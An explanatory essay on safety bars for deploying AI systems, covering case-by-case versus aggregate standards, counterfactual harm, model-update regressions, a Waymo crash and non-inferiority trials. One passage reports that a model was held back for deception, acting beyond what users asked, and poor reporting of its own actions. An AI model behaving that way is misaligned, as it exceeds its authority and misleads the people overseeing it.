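# No Worse in Any Case or Better on Average: Two Bars for Deploying AI Systems

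## What is the difference between "no worse in any case" and "better on average"?

Before an AI system takes over a task from people or an older system, a regulator or company has to decide how well it must perform. The task might be driving a car, checking a scan for signs of cancer, or handling files on a user's computer. Both the AI system and whatever it replaces make mistakes, so the decision depends on comparing their failures. The "no worse in any case" standard requires that no individual case turn out worse than it would have without the AI system. The "better on average" standard requires only that total harm fall. A system can meet the second standard but not the first if it reduces total harm while making some cases worse.

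### A worked example

Suppose people handle 1,000 cases of some task and fail in 50. An AI system, given the same 1,000 cases, would fail in 20. Each case concerns one person, and for now every failure does the same amount of harm.

Of the system's 20 failures, 12 fall in cases where humans would have failed too. The system also spares 38 people whose cases humans would have got wrong, and in 942 cases neither would fail. The system's other 8 failures harm people whose cases humans would have handled correctly. These eight people are the newly harmed. Identifying them requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case had humans handled it. In this example, that information is given.

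The aggregate bar permits deployment if total or average harm is lower than before, regardless of who gains or loses. The system clears it, since failures drop from 50 to 20 and the failure rate from 5% to 2%. The case-by-case bar permits deployment only if no individual case turns out worse than it would have. The system fails this bar because eight cases turn out worse, and even one would have been enough. The case-by-case bar can therefore rank systems oddly, accepting one that fails in 49 of the original 50 cases and nowhere else but rejecting one that fails only once in the whole thousand, if that failure is new.

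Counting failures is a simplification, because some failures do more harm than others. If each of the eight new failures did five times the harm of an ordinary one, they would add 40 units of harm to the 12 from the other failures. The total would be 52, compared with the original 50, so the system would also fail the "better on average" bar.

Much real guidance sits between these two bars. The group-by-group bar permits deployment only if the system raises the risk of no defined group, such as cyclists or patients over 70. Suppose the 1,000 cases divide into a large group A and a small group B, with these results:

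| | Cases | Failures by people | Failures by the AI system | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 45 | 11 | 5% to 1.2% |
| Group B | 100 | 5 | 9 | 5% to 9% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 5% to 2% |

The system fails this bar too. Failures in group B rise from five to nine, nearly doubling its risk. The bottom row of the table doesn't show this increase because group A is nine times as large and its gains outweigh the loss. At least four of the eight newly harmed must belong to group B, but the group totals don't show which group the other four are in.

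*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives a starker hypothetical, in which total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. Vehicles with this effect would pass an aggregate bar.

Whether a system passes a group-by-group bar depends on which groups are defined. If nobody recorded the trait that separates group A from group B, an evaluator might instead split the cases into two halves, each with 450 cases from A and 50 from B. Both halves would probably show a large average improvement, which would hide the extra failures in group B. A rule of this type therefore needs a list of groups, or at least a principle for choosing them.

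For each case, let *h* be 1 if people would fail and 0 if they would not, and let *a* be the same for the AI system. The case-by-case bar requires *a* ≤ *h* in every case. The group-by-group bar requires that the sum of *a* within each group be no larger than the sum of *h*. The aggregate bar requires that the sum of *a* over all cases be smaller than the sum of *h*. Adding up the inequalities shows that a system that passes case by case also passes for any grouping and cannot raise the total. The converse is false. As the example shows, the total can fall while the number of failures in group B rises, and even if the number fell in both groups, some people in each could be newly harmed.

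### What the system is measured against

The discussion so far has referred to failures by "people" without specifying which people. The comparator is whatever the system is measured against, such as the average driver, a careful and competent driver, a doctor, or the previous version of the software. Choosing a comparator is a separate decision from choosing a bar, though people often treat them as one.

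The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, places the careful and competent driver above the average one. The average includes drivers who have the skill but do not always take care, as well as those who are distracted, impaired or drunk. Suppose the 50 failures in the example are the average driver's, and careful and competent drivers would have failed in only 15 of the same 1,000 cases. With 20 failures, the AI system passes the aggregate bar when compared with the average driver but misses the same bar when compared with the careful and competent one.

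Using a demanding comparator, such as a careful driver, does not turn an aggregate bar into a case-by-case one. A system that fails 10 times would do better in total than a careful driver who fails 15 times, but all 10 failures could still harm people the careful driver would have kept safe.

A safety standard can specify a comparator without specifying whether the system must match it overall or in every case. The Department for Transport describes three standards that the Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, put forward for self-driving vehicles. One was "overall, safer than the average human driver", which sets an aggregate bar and makes the average driver the comparator. Another, "as safe as a competent and careful human driver", specifies only the comparator. It could mean as safe in total, for each kind of road user, or in every situation the vehicle meets. The third used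 as its comparator a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinion was divided beyond that.

Rules already in force have the same gap. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined a UN regulation and a European Union one on automated driving and found that both take human driving performance as their baseline. It also found it unclear how a developer could address anything beyond net accident statistics in practice. Comparing net accident statistics with a human baseline amounts to an aggregate bar, whether or not the drafters intended one.

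The comparator also needs a definition. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering an unusually concrete one: a careful and competent driver is someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Proposed UN guidance is looser. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it treats the competent and careful driver as a "technology-neutral comparator", says manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the idea, and considers no single approach better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same wording but measure their systems against rather different drivers.

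### Winners, losers and compensation

Economists have older names for much of this distinction. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* gives formal versions of both, and the reference entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* notes that the second is also called the potential Pareto improvement test because the payments are theoretical.

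Replacing people with the AI system in the example is not a Pareto improvement, because eight people are made worse off, but it can still pass the Kaldor-Hicks test. If each failure costs its victim £10,000, the 38 people spared gain £380,000 in total and the eight newly harmed lose £80,000. Each of the 38 could pay about £2,100 to fully compensate the eight and still be better off. In practice, the eight would normally bear their own losses, and anyone killed by a failure could not be compensated.

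The case-by-case bar thus resembles the Pareto standard, except that it does not require anyone to gain. The aggregate bar resembles the Kaldor-Hicks test, but the two can give different results, because the bar may count injuries or deaths where the test counts what people would pay. Cost-benefit analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an attempt to put the Kaldor-Hicks test into practice, adds up what each person would be willing to pay, which depends partly on wealth. If the eight losers were rich and would each pay £60,000 to avoid a failure, their combined loss would be £480,000. The change would then fail the Kaldor-Hicks test even though failures had fallen from 50 to 20. If the eight were poor, their injuries would count for less in the same calculation. Anyone who sets an aggregate bar therefore has to state its unit of harm.

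### Before and after the outcome

"Nobody is worse off" can also mean two things, depending on when one judges a policy. One can judge it ex ante, by the risks people face before the outcome is known, or ex post, by what actually happened to them.

If none of the 1,000 people in the example knows whether they belong to group A or group B before their cases are handled, each faces a 5% chance of failure with people in charge and a 2% chance with the AI system. Ex ante, all of them are better off with the system, although ex post eight have suffered a harm they would have escaped with people in charge. If everyone learns their group beforehand, the system stays the same, but the new information lowers the risk for those in group A to 1.2% and raises it for those in group B to 9%. The change is then no longer good for everyone, even ex ante.

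Philosophers illustrate the distinction with a vaccination case devised by Johann Frick and set out in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 deaths are expected. Judged ex post, by how things turn out, the gravest complaint is that of a child who dies, which counts in favour of the first vaccine. Judged ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand, the second is better for every child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives each child a value of 8 and the second an expected value of 9.99.

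Under the ex ante Pareto principle, a decision-maker should choose whatever option has the higher expected utility for every person. Rüger ultimately rejects the principle, but its definition helps to classify the bars. The case-by-case bar is ex post because it concerns how each case turns out, while the group-by-group bar is ex ante because it concerns the risk that members of a group face. Evaluators can apply the aggregate bar to the harm they expect before launch or to the harm they have counted afterwards.

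### Who has to choose

Regulators face the choice between the two bars when they approve automated cars or clear medical devices, and AI companies face it when they release a model. Few of them apply either bar in its pure form.

Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles combines several bars. The section of the Automated Vehicles Act headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024) calls for safety at least equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also requires the principles to aim for better road safety than Britain would have without these vehicles, which is an aggregate bar with a different comparator. In its consultation, the Department for Transport says that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but its draft principle is milder and aims to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The rise in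 group B from 5% to 9% would rule out the example system under the consultation's explanation, but under the draft principle it would do so only if the rise were judged disproportionate.

US medical device law starts from an aggregate test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. The FDA, the country's medical regulator, also describes a requirement that a device give clinically significant results in "a significant portion of the target population". This requirement guards against a device that benefits only a few patients, but it does not forbid extra risk to other patients.

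Companies that release general-purpose models have more freedom, and they often compare a new model with the previous one. OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices for managing the most serious risks go beyond current legal requirements, so the company sets part of the bar itself. In September 2026 it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company saw high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken. If those two results decided the matter, OpenAI was applying something close to a group-by-group bar, with kinds of behaviour in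 place of groups of people. The model might have passed a bar based on its average across all the safety tests.

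## Can anyone tell whether an AI system did worse in a particular case?

The worked example listed the eight people newly harmed, but real evaluators rarely have such a list, because most cases happen only once. If an AI system reads a patient's scan and misses a tumour, the hospital's records will show the miss but not what a doctor would have seen. Records of scans read by doctors likewise don't show what the system would have found. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it remains even after the outcome is known. As Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, a doctor who treats a patient and sees the result still cannot observe how the same patient would have fared untreated.

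Evaluators can learn how often people and the AI system each fail, for instance by randomly assigning cases to one or the other. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that such an experiment shows the pattern of outcomes under each option, but does not show how any one person affected would fare under both.

### What failure rates reveal about the newly harmed

The two failure rates limit how many people a system can have newly harmed. Let *h* now be the share of all cases in which people fail, *a* the share in which the AI system fails, and *b* the share in which both would fail. A person is newly harmed when the system fails and people would not have, so the share of cases with new harm is *a* − *b*.

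Nobody observes *b*, but it cannot be larger than either failure rate. If *a* is no larger than *h*, all the system's failures could fall in cases that people would also have got wrong, leaving nobody newly harmed. If *a* is larger than *h*, at least *a* − *h* must be new. At the other extreme, the two sets of failures overlap as little as possible. When *h* and *a* add up to 1 or less, they need not overlap at all, and every failure of the system could be new. When they add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least *a* + *h* − 1, and subtracting that from *a* leaves 1 − *h*. Therefore:

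max(0, *a* − *h*) ≤ share newly harmed ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *h*)

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with deriving these limits in 2004.

In the example *h* is 5% and *a* is 2%, so the number of people newly harmed could be anything from 0 to 20. The system would pass the case-by-case bar if the number were 0, but if it were 20, the system would spare all 50 people whom humans would have failed and harm 20 others. More data would not narrow this range, because it is this wide even when the evaluator knows both rates exactly.

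Splitting the cases by group helps. In group A, where the system fails 11 times, between 0 and 11 people could be newly harmed. In group B, at least four of the system's nine failures must be new, so the number is between 4 and 9. Adding the groups gives a range of 4 to 20. The evaluator therefore knows that the system fails the case-by-case bar, although nobody could identify any of the people newly harmed.

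### Using more information about each case

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, generalised this approach from a few groups to everything an evaluator has recorded about a case beforehand, such as a patient's age, test results and medical history. Statisticians call these characteristics covariates. Let *h*(*x*) and *a*(*x*) be the two failure rates among cases with characteristics *x*. The evaluator works out the limits for each kind of case and averages them over all cases:

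average of max(0, *a*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)) ≤ share newly harmed ≤ average of min(*a*(*x*), 1 − *h*(*x*))

Kallus proved that these limits are sharp, meaning that the same data cannot support tighter ones.

The upper limit is harder to change than the lower one. It falls only if the evaluator can find a kind of case in which people usually fail and the system often does too. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cases share a warning sign, and people fail in 18 of them and the system in 6. People would have handled only two of the 20 cases correctly, so at most two of the system's six failures can be new. The upper limit for the whole set then falls from 20 to 16. Few such signs exist when failures are rare and hard to predict, as they are for a good driver.

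This makes it harder to prove that a system meets the case-by-case bar than to prove that it doesn't. An evaluator can show that a system doesn't meet the bar by finding one kind of case in which it fails more often than people do. Showing that it does requires an upper limit of zero, which is possible only if, in every kind of case, either the system never fails or people always do.

Kallus also tried the method on a French experiment that compared standard benefits, public counselling and private counselling for job seekers. Success meant finding work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average success rate. Without covariates, the results were compatible with nobody losing out. When Kallus included covariates, the lower limit on the share of people who would lose out was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error.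 Some people who would have found work with private counselling would therefore have remained unemployed with public counselling.

The method requires that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else that affects the outcome influences who handles them. Randomisation ensures this, but ordinary records may not. If a hospital sends its hardest scans to doctors, for example, the doctors will look worse unless the hospital records how hard each scan was. Every kind of case must also have some chance of going to the AI system and some chance of going to a person. How one case is handled must not affect the outcome of another, which is doubtful for cars that share a road. The cases in the study must also resemble those the system will handle in use.

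The calculation also assumes that there is a fact about what people would have done in each case. Yet a doctor might spot a tumour in the morning and miss it on the same scan at night. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) finds that when people have no fixed response, the probability of harm is positive in almost every situation, even where treatment improves a patient's chances. Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the example faced a 5% chance of failure with humans and, independently, a 2% chance with the AI system. The system would be the better bet for every one of them, but it would still fail in about 19 cases where humans would have succeeded (1,000 × 2% × 95%). If outcomes involve this much luck, almost any system that ever makes a mistake will fail the case-by-case bar.

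### Putting a number on counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposed a measure that an AI system could use to weigh such harms before it acts. Its first example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, and the first never kills anyone who would have lived. But half of the 20% killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without it.

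Their formula compares the action taken, *a*, with a default action, *ā*, such as giving no treatment. (Here *a* is an action and no longer a failure rate.) With a finite list of possible outcomes, it is:

harm = Σ P(*Y*ā = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *x* is the patient's circumstances, *y* is what happened, and *U* is how good a result is for the patient. The harm is a sum over every outcome *y*\* that the default could have produced. Each term is the amount by which *y*\* would have been better for the patient, or zero if it would not have been better, multiplied by the probability of *y*\* given what happened. A matching formula gives the benefit. On average, benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility, which in the worked example is 38 people spared minus 8 newly harmed, or 30.

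Richens and colleagues then subtract a penalty, λ times the harm, from the utility of each action. With λ at zero, this is an aggregate bar, and as λ grows it approaches the case-by-case bar. The example system spares 38 people and newly harms 8, so it comes out ahead if 38 is more than 8 × (1 + λ), which requires a λ below 3.75. But an evaluator would not know that 8 people were newly harmed. If *n* people are newly harmed, the system must spare *n* + 30 for the totals to match, and the break-even λ is 30/*n*. If *n* could be anywhere from 4 to 20, the break-even λ could be anywhere from 7.5 to 1.5, so an evaluator who had chosen a λ of 3 could not tell whether to approve the system.

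The same difficulty affects their main example, the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Using a model fitted to randomised trial data, with no drug as the default, they found that 19.3 mg a day had the best average effect. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. These figures depend on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at zero, and no trial can check that link. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that outcome statistics alone cannot identify counterfactuals, and they assume that the causal model is known.

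The measure also depends on the default. In one of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. She has done him no harm if the default is no gift, but she has harmed him if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid, because the default is then to hand them over. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which defends a different definition, gives a similar example of a customer who leaves no tip, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default. Applying the measure to an AI system therefore requires choosing a comparator as the default.

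A related puzzle arises if Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have. Bob ends up no worse off than he would have been, yet most people would say Alice harmed him. By the simple comparison, the AI system in the example would likewise have harmed none of the 12 people for whom humans would also have failed. Richens and colleagues deal with the robbery by leaving out the effect of Alice's act on Eve, which requires another judgement, about which effects to count.

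Dawid and Senn reject the whole approach as "dangerously misguided". They describe a treatment with which 49% of patients recover, compared with 21% without it. The share harmed could be anything from 0 to 21%, and the share helped anything from 28% to 49%. A doctor who gave each harmed patient three times the weight of each helped patient and assumed the worst would withhold the treatment, and 21 patients in every 100 would recover instead of 49. Dawid and Senn argue that any rule that departs from maximising expected recoveries will lead to fewer recoveries. That is correct, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and who therefore does not judge a treatment by recoveries alone.

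Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer a different, "interventionist" definition of harm that experiments can test. Under this definition, a treatment harms a patient if, for people with the same relevant features, its expected results are worse than those of the alternative. This standard applies before the outcome is known and is close to a group-by-group bar with groups as fine as the evidence allows. They argue that it fits medical practice better, because doctors who use a treatment that trials have found non-inferior are exercising due care even if some of their patients would have done better on the older one. In a later exchange with two defenders of the counterfactual approach, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argued that both kinds of analysis lead to the same decisions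 in uncontroversial settings.

Another objection, which matters for products that change often, is that a series of changes can each help at least as many people as it harms and still leave most people worse off than at the start. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine two drugs for latent tuberculosis and a rule that doctors should switch treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose. Strong antibiotics pass when compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics pass when compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would, so under the rule doctors should then go back to no treatment. This circle arises because the rule ignores how much each patient gains or loses, and because the comparator changes at each step. A company that compared each software version only with the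 previous one could go round the same circle. The strict case-by-case bar avoids this, because if no case gets worse at any step, none can be worse at the end.

### When both systems can handle the same case

For some tasks, evaluators can observe both the human's result and the AI system's result on the same case. A hospital can give its doctors and an AI system the same stored scans, choosing scans for which later tests have settled the right answer. Evaluators can then count the scans that only the doctors read correctly, which gives them a single number instead of a range such as 0 to 20. This count measures correct answers rather than patients' health, since some missed tumours would never have caused trouble. Doctors may also read archived scans more carefully than they read scans on a busy shift.

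Software updates suit this method especially well because a developer can rerun the old version. When the new version gets a case wrong that the old one got right, researchers call it a negative flip, the software equivalent of a newly harmed person.

Negative flips are common even when average accuracy does not change. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would produce new mistakes on about 5.2% of the images and correct about as many. Replacing a much older classifier with a far more accurate one still produced new mistakes on 3% of the images.

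Developers can reduce the number of negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. In one test this cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the new model's overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Copying the old model exactly would eliminate negative flips but improve nothing. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues started with a strict constraint, requiring the negative flip rate to be either zero, which is the case-by-case bar, or below a fixed cap, and then relaxed it into an extra term in training.

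Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines updates to small models with openly available weights. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems used in the analysis. Each newer version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues, because Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, while Yan and colleagues divide by all cases.

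Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would let a company send risky questions back to the old model. The new model's low confidence in its answer was the best sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how much the two versions' predictions differed more often added useful information. No single signal worked best everywhere, so such a fallback would catch some negative flips and miss others.

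They took one answer per question, with randomness switched off. Chatbots usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same version can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and a single change from right to wrong may be chance. Many requests also have no single right answer. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) instead measured how reliably models met specific requirements, and found that performance fell in 22.9% of the cases it examined after updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who tests only what the instructions mention could miss such losses, just as an evaluator can miss losses in a group that nobody recorded.

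### The Santa Monica crash

Driving does not allow such clean comparisons. Other road users react to what a car does, so an analyst who wants to know how a human would have handled a crash has to simulate a human driver. A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how much the answer depends on the simulation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, gave a preliminary account of a collision in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). An empty Waymo robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and was travelling at 17 mph along a neighbouring street. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing on the other side and ran from behind a large SUV into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb and reported minor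 injuries.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, she fared better than she would have with a human driver.

The figure of 14 mph comes from a reference-driver model, which is a simulated human driver. Analysts reconstruct the scene and put the simulated driver in the car's place. That driver takes some time to recognise the danger and respond, then tries to avoid the collision, and the simulation calculates the speed of any impact that still occurs. Waymo's model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, which makes it a tougher comparison than the average driver.

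Suppose both the robotaxi and the human brake at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 1.2. A car at 17 mph covers the extra two metres in just over a quarter of a second, so by this rough calculation, the claimed advantage would amount to braking about that much sooner.

The comparison apparently starts when the girl comes into view, and assumes that the human driver has the robotaxi's position and speed at that moment. But a human might have approached the school at a different speed. The table shows what would happen if the girl appeared the same distance ahead of drivers going at different speeds, who each took one second to respond and then braked at 0.8 g. The distance is set so that the driver going 17 mph hits her at 14 mph, matching Waymo's figure.

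| Speed when the girl appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | about 8 mph |
| 12 mph | no impact |

The driver doing 15 mph would hit the girl at about 10 mph with a response time of half a second, and at about 5 mph with a response time of one and a half seconds. The other results would not change. The calculation leaves out steering and the girl's movement, so it does not reconstruct the crash, but it does show that a few miles an hour on the approach can matter more than fast reactions. With an impact speed under 6 mph, the robotaxi did better than the simulated driver who approached at 17 mph and worse than the one who approached at 12.

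In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" as it approached, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians about. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits. A driver who is fully attentive, in the sense of reacting quickly when a child appears, may still not have slowed down beforehand in case one did.

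The speed limits do not show what a careful driver would have done. According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. A car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, said that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. Riggs was comparing the robotaxi with how people often drive, while NHTSA's question implies a comparison with a careful driver.

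The comparison could also begin before the approach. If the robotaxi's passenger would otherwise have walked to the school, no car would have been there for the girl to run in front of. If a parent would have driven the passenger, a car might well have been there, perhaps travelling faster. The case-by-case bar therefore needs both a comparator and a rule for when a case begins, and the same crash can pass or fail depending on that rule.

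Neither federal agency appears to have published a conclusion. The NTSB's account of 3 March 2026 did not determine the probable cause, and it gave neither the speed at impact nor the car's speed in the 15 mph zone. Police said early on that the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Where she crossed is relevant to who was at fault, but not to how fast a careful driver would have been going. For now, Waymo is the only source for the 6 mph and 14 mph figures.

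## How do medical trials decide that a new system is not unacceptably worse?

Medical researchers can rarely observe how the same patient would have done on a different treatment, so they compare groups of patients. They run a superiority trial to show that a new treatment is better than the standard one. But many new treatments offer roughly the same benefit at lower cost or with fewer side effects. For these, researchers often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new treatment could be worse by more than an agreed amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

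This test allows the new treatment to do more harm on average than the old one, as long as the extra harm stays within the margin. It therefore differs from both the case-by-case bar and the aggregate bar.

### The test step by step

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to read scans that doctors now read. Researchers first choose an outcome to compare, here the share of diseased patients whose disease the doctor or AI system misses. Before seeing any results, they also set the margin, say one percentage point, or one extra missed case per 100 diseased patients.

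They then write down the null hypothesis, which is the claim the trial tries to disprove. In a non-inferiority trial, the null hypothesis is that the new system is unacceptably worse. If *m*AI and *m*D are the true miss rates of the AI system and the doctors, and *M* is the margin:

null hypothesis: *m*AI − *m*D ≥ *M*

alternative: *m*AI − *m*D < *M*

The researchers randomly assign patients to one reader or the other, until each arm contains 10,000 people who turn out to have the disease. Doctors miss 500 of theirs (5.0%) and the AI system misses 520 (5.2%), a difference of 0.2 points. Chance affects both counts, so the researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of such trials. The standard error of the difference is:

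√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 10,000) ≈ 0.31 points

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.2 gives an interval of about −0.4 to +0.8.

The decision depends only on the upper end of the interval. Since that value, 0.8, is below the margin of 1, the researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the AI system non-inferior, even though its estimated miss rate is higher than the doctors'. The trial doesn't settle whether the system meets the aggregate bar, because the interval includes both a small gain and a small loss.

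The result also depends on the size of the trial. In the table, the miss rates stay at 5.0% and 5.2%, and only the number of patients changes.

| Diseased patients per arm | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Result with a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.7 to +2.1 | Does not pass |
| 10,000 | −0.4 to +0.8 | Passes |
| 200,000 | +0.06 to +0.34 | Passes |

In the largest trial, the whole interval is above zero. This is strong evidence that the AI system misses more disease than doctors do, but the system still passes. The main American guide to these trials, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), says that a drug can meet the standard even when the data show it to be "actually inferior" to its comparator.

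A narrow margin needs a large trial. If the AI system and the doctors both miss 5% of diseased patients, a trial needs about 10,000 diseased patients per arm to have a 90% chance of passing the system with a margin of one percentage point. It needs about 40,000 per arm for half a point and a million for a tenth of a point. With a margin of zero, the test becomes a superiority test, and a system exactly as good as the doctors would pass only 2.5% of the time, however large the trial.

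### How regulators set the margin

The FDA's guidance covers only trials of the effectiveness of drugs and biological products, but trials of medical AI have borrowed the design. The guidance distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the standard treatment compared with a placebo, so a new drug that loses all of M1 is no better than a placebo. M2 is the largest loss that doctors would find acceptable, and it can never be larger than M1.

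The FDA illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA cautiously used 2.1 as M1. It then judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so it set M2 at 1.05 points, or about ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

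M1 comes from past trials because a non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group. Researchers choose this design mainly when withholding an effective treatment would be unethical. Without a placebo group, they have to assume that the standard treatment works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. This assumption can fail, as the streptokinase example shows. Death rates among heart attack patients on placebo were falling, so a drug that prevented the same fraction of deaths would have saved fewer lives per 1,000 patients than before, and the 2.1 points would have been too large.

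For later drugs of this kind, the FDA switched to ratios. When a drug called tenecteplase was compared with alteplase, the FDA estimated that alteplase reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have a risk of at most 0.89 times that on placebo, which is 0.89 / 0.78, or 1.14, times the risk on alteplase. The trial found an upper confidence limit of 1.104 for the ratio of tenecteplase's risk to alteplase's, and the FDA approved the drug.

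If the standard treatment does nothing in the new trial, a useless new treatment will look just as good. A sloppy trial can also make a worse treatment look as good as the standard one, because anything that makes the two groups more alike helps the new treatment pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* calculates that if 10% of participants switch to the other arm, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Doctors who quietly check scans that only the AI system was supposed to read would have a similar effect. A placebo group would expose the problem, and European regulators suggest including one wherever possible, but *Through the looking glass* points out that this is often unethical when a treatment is known to save lives.

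M1 hardly restricts AI that reads scans. In the example, screening would miss every case if nobody read the scans, so the doctors' whole effect is 95 points, and almost any working system would keep some of it. How much extra harm a trial allows depends on M2, which is a judgement about what loss is worth accepting and in return for what.

### What the loss has to buy

Patients have no reason to accept a less effective treatment unless they get something else in return. The FDA allows a wider M2 when the new product has fewer serious side effects or another advantage, and expects a narrower one when failure means death or other irreversible harm. The FDA also notes that researchers running large heart trials seldom set the margin below half of the standard drug's effect, even where a smaller margin would make clinical sense, because the trial would become too big to run.

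Researchers don't always show that the advantage exists. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that in a substantial number of them the new treatment had no clear advantage or only a theoretical one. Trials comparing coronary stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often used relative margins above 1.5, which allow the new device to cause over 50% more bad outcomes. The review also describes dissolving scaffolds, which were meant to require a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs than ordinary stents and to cause fewer late clots. It warns that such expected benefits may not exist, or that the new device may even do worse.

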